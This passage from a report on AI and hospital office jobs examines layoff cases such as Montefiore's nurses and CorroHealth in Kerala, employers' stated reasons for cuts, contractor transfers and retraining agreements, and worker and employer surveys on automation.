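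Montefiore calls the union's account "inaccurate and misleading" and denies that Datavant replaced the nurses. A spokesperson described the tool as a nonclinical program for paperwork but did not tell Prism whether it uses AI. Datavant describes it on its website as an AI platform. Another nurse, Ajita Mathew, told Bronx Times that management had denied it was AI and said "someone" would click on the relevant parts of the chart and send them to the insurer.

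The label matters to the union because it argues that the layoffs break its new contract, which includes safeguards against AI. The effect on employment depends more on who or what does the clicking. If a clerk does it, the task has moved from a nurse to a lower-paid worker, possibly a medical records specialist, whereas if software does nearly all of it, the task has been displaced.

The case also shows a limit of scoring whole occupations. These nurses would normally count as registered nurses, most of whom care for patients directly, so the occupation's score would be a poor measure of AI exposure for nurses who read files all day. The same problem applies to other hospital desk jobs with clinical titles.

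AI-related layoffs may still be rare among nurses. LaborPress' *Twelve Laid Off NYSNA-Represented Nurses At Montefiore Hospital In The Bronx* describes the Montefiore case as one of the first such layoffs handled by the nurses' parent union, National Nurses United, which has more than 225,000 members according to NYSNA. This is weak evidence about medical coders, whose work is more exposed to AI.

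### When employers name AI themselves

Some employers attribute cuts to AI. Revere Health, a Utah physician group, planned 177 layoffs after hiring the contractor IKS Health. *Utah physician group to lay off 177 employees*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes a news release saying that machine learning and automated claims processing would replace "traditional manual processes." This is better evidence of displacement than an outsider's accusation, but IKS also supplies staff, so its employees may have taken over part of the work.

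Innovaccer, a health-data software company, cut 340 jobs in May 2026. Its chief executive's email was titled "Moving Forward as an AI-Native Company," and LatestLY reports that AI had automated workflows that used to need larger teams. The workers who lost their jobs were not hospital records staff. A technology company also has a reason to credit AI, because investors may prefer that explanation to slow sales.

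If a union contract restricts AI, the union has a reason to classify a tool as AI and the hospital has a reason not to. Dismissed workers may sincerely blame the newest technology in the office for their dismissal without having seen the company's accounts.

In March 2025, New York State added a question to its layoff-notice form about whether automation contributed to the layoffs. No employer answered yes in the roughly 750 notices filed over the next few months. Employers may have been telling the truth, or they may have preferred not to acknowledge automation's role in public. The form would also miss Montefiore's 12 nurses, because the state requires notice only for layoffs of at least 25 people.

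Ordinary budget cuts can look like automation because hospitals in financial trouble tend to protect patient care. The Georgia health system Wellstar cut 761 jobs, about 2% of its workforce, and concentrated on corporate and administrative roles (Kuchno, 2026, *Wellstar cuts 761 jobs*). At the Pennsylvania system UPMC, 200 layoffs fell mainly on nonclinical staff (Halleman, 2026, *UPMC to lay off 200 employees, cut 300 open positions*). Office jobs have high AI exposure scores, so such cuts would fall more heavily on exposed workers even if no hospital had bought any AI.

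News reports can also understate job losses. Employers rarely announce the removal of vacant posts, which made up 60% of the 500 posts cut at UPMC and 71% of those cut at Dartmouth in September. In Kerala, the workers' group Prathidhwani told Onmanorama that technology companies press people to resign when a project ends, which leaves no layoff to report. Reallocation is also unlikely to make the news, for example when a hospital installs coding software and moves three coders into auditing. Collected cases can therefore show that some displacement happens, but not how common it is.

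### Moving people to other work

The largest transfer of hospital office staff among these reports occurred when Tower Health in Pennsylvania hired an outside company to deal with insurers and collect payments. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), 675 Tower Health employees went to work for that company. The transfer was unrelated to retraining. The employees kept jobs, but their new employer may later move or automate the work with less attention from the hospital's community.

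At Dartmouth, people without an offer from Conifer will receive severance pay and help with their job search, and may apply for other roles in the health system. People with an offer get no severance, VTDigger reports, so refusing the new employer costs them money. In its letter, Montefiore similarly promised to look for suitable positions under the union contract, a much weaker commitment than guaranteeing workers a job.

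CorroHealth agreed to pay its workers five months' gross salary on top of the two months it had already announced, according to People Matters. It also proposed to relocate 12% of the staff, or about 100 people, to its other centers. The Kerala government rejected the relocation proposal after employees said they doubted their jobs at those centers would be secure.

The state then arranged for G-Tech, an association of technology companies, to open a recruitment platform for 600 of the workers and train those who lacked the skills needed. The companies would hire on merit, so no worker was guaranteed a job, although Kerala Kaumudi's *CorroHealth crisis* (2026) presents the plan as new jobs on the way. Manorama News' *കോറോ ഹെൽത്ത് പിരിച്ചുവിടൽ* (2026) reports that employees rejected it. A medical coder with a degree in botany or zoology would also be at a disadvantage when applying for software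 jobs.

Kaiser Permanente made a firmer commitment when it introduced electronic records in the 2000s. It agreed with its unions that covered workers would not lose their employment because of the new system, and it offered retraining to people whose jobs disappeared, such as the clerks who fetched and filed paper charts. In return, management got more freedom to change duties. The agreement protected existing workers but not the number of jobs, because Kaiser could still leave posts empty as people retired. It also depended on strong unions and a growing employer with other vacancies, and both may be missing at a coding contractor in Kochi.

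### What workers say in surveys

Surveys can reach workers who kept their jobs but whose work changed. However, many surveys of these occupations ask about opinions instead of duties, and some predate current AI tools.

Radiographers have worried more about skills and training than about losing their jobs. Clare Rainey and colleagues surveyed 411 UK radiographers in 2021 and found that 57% of those in diagnostic imaging did not feel adequately trained to use AI at work. In 2023 Theophilus Akudjedu and colleagues published a global survey with 314 valid responses, more than half from North America. Respondents expected AI to make workflows smoother, but they worried mainly about losing skills and giving patients less personal care. The concern about skills is consistent with the trials of guided scanning, in which software did some of the skilled work.

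Both surveys were open online questionnaires, so no one can calculate a meaningful response rate. People who answer a questionnaire about AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do, and this can greatly distort the results. Suppose a professional society emails 5,000 radiographers, 500 reply, and 300 of those fear for their jobs. The reported figure would be 60%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the other 4,500 shared the fear, to 96%, if all of them did. A larger sample wouldn't help much if the same kind of people kept replying.

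Laboratory staff tend to describe automation as a remedy for short staffing. In a 2024 Harris Poll of 400 US laboratory professionals, 89% agreed that their laboratory needed automation to keep up with demand. Siemens Healthineers, which sells laboratory automation, sponsored the poll, and respondents could agree without expecting to keep their own jobs. Still, the result is consistent with the argument that a laboratory with too few staff for its workload can automate without dismissing anyone.

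In 2023, the American Health Information Management Association and the research group NORC surveyed more than 2,500 records professionals. About two-thirds reported persistent staff shortages, and three-quarters thought the workforce needed new skills to work with AI. Members of a professional association are more likely than other records staff to be managers or hold advanced certificates, so the survey may miss the beginners whose work is easiest to automate.

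In October 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 employed US adults from a randomly recruited panel about AI at work. While 52% were worried about its future use, only 32% thought it would reduce their own job opportunities in the long run, and 6% thought it would increase them. A question about worry alone would therefore overstate the fear of displacement. The results cover all occupations, so they don't show whether medical coders are more afraid than sonographers.

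These opinions don't measure how AI changed anyone's job. It would be more useful to survey the same coders every year, including those who leave their jobs, about how many hours they spend assigning codes, checking software and questioning physicians. The results could distinguish coders who became auditors from those who became unemployed, but without a comparison group they couldn't show that AI caused the change.

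### What employers plan

Employers' plans are mixed too. The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* asked more than 1,000 large employers worldwide how they would respond to AI by 2030. Of these, 77% planned to retrain existing staff to work with AI, 47% planned to move people from jobs that AI would displace to other parts of the business, and 41% planned to cut staff where AI could do their work.

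The survey covers many industries, and hospitals may have less freedom than other employers to change who does what. Executives may also prefer to report plans for training, which sound better than plans for layoffs, and either kind of plan can change with the budget. Still, 77% of employers planned retraining and 41% planned job cuts, so at least 18% must have planned both. A hospital that trains five coders as auditors and leaves ten other posts empty would be in that group.
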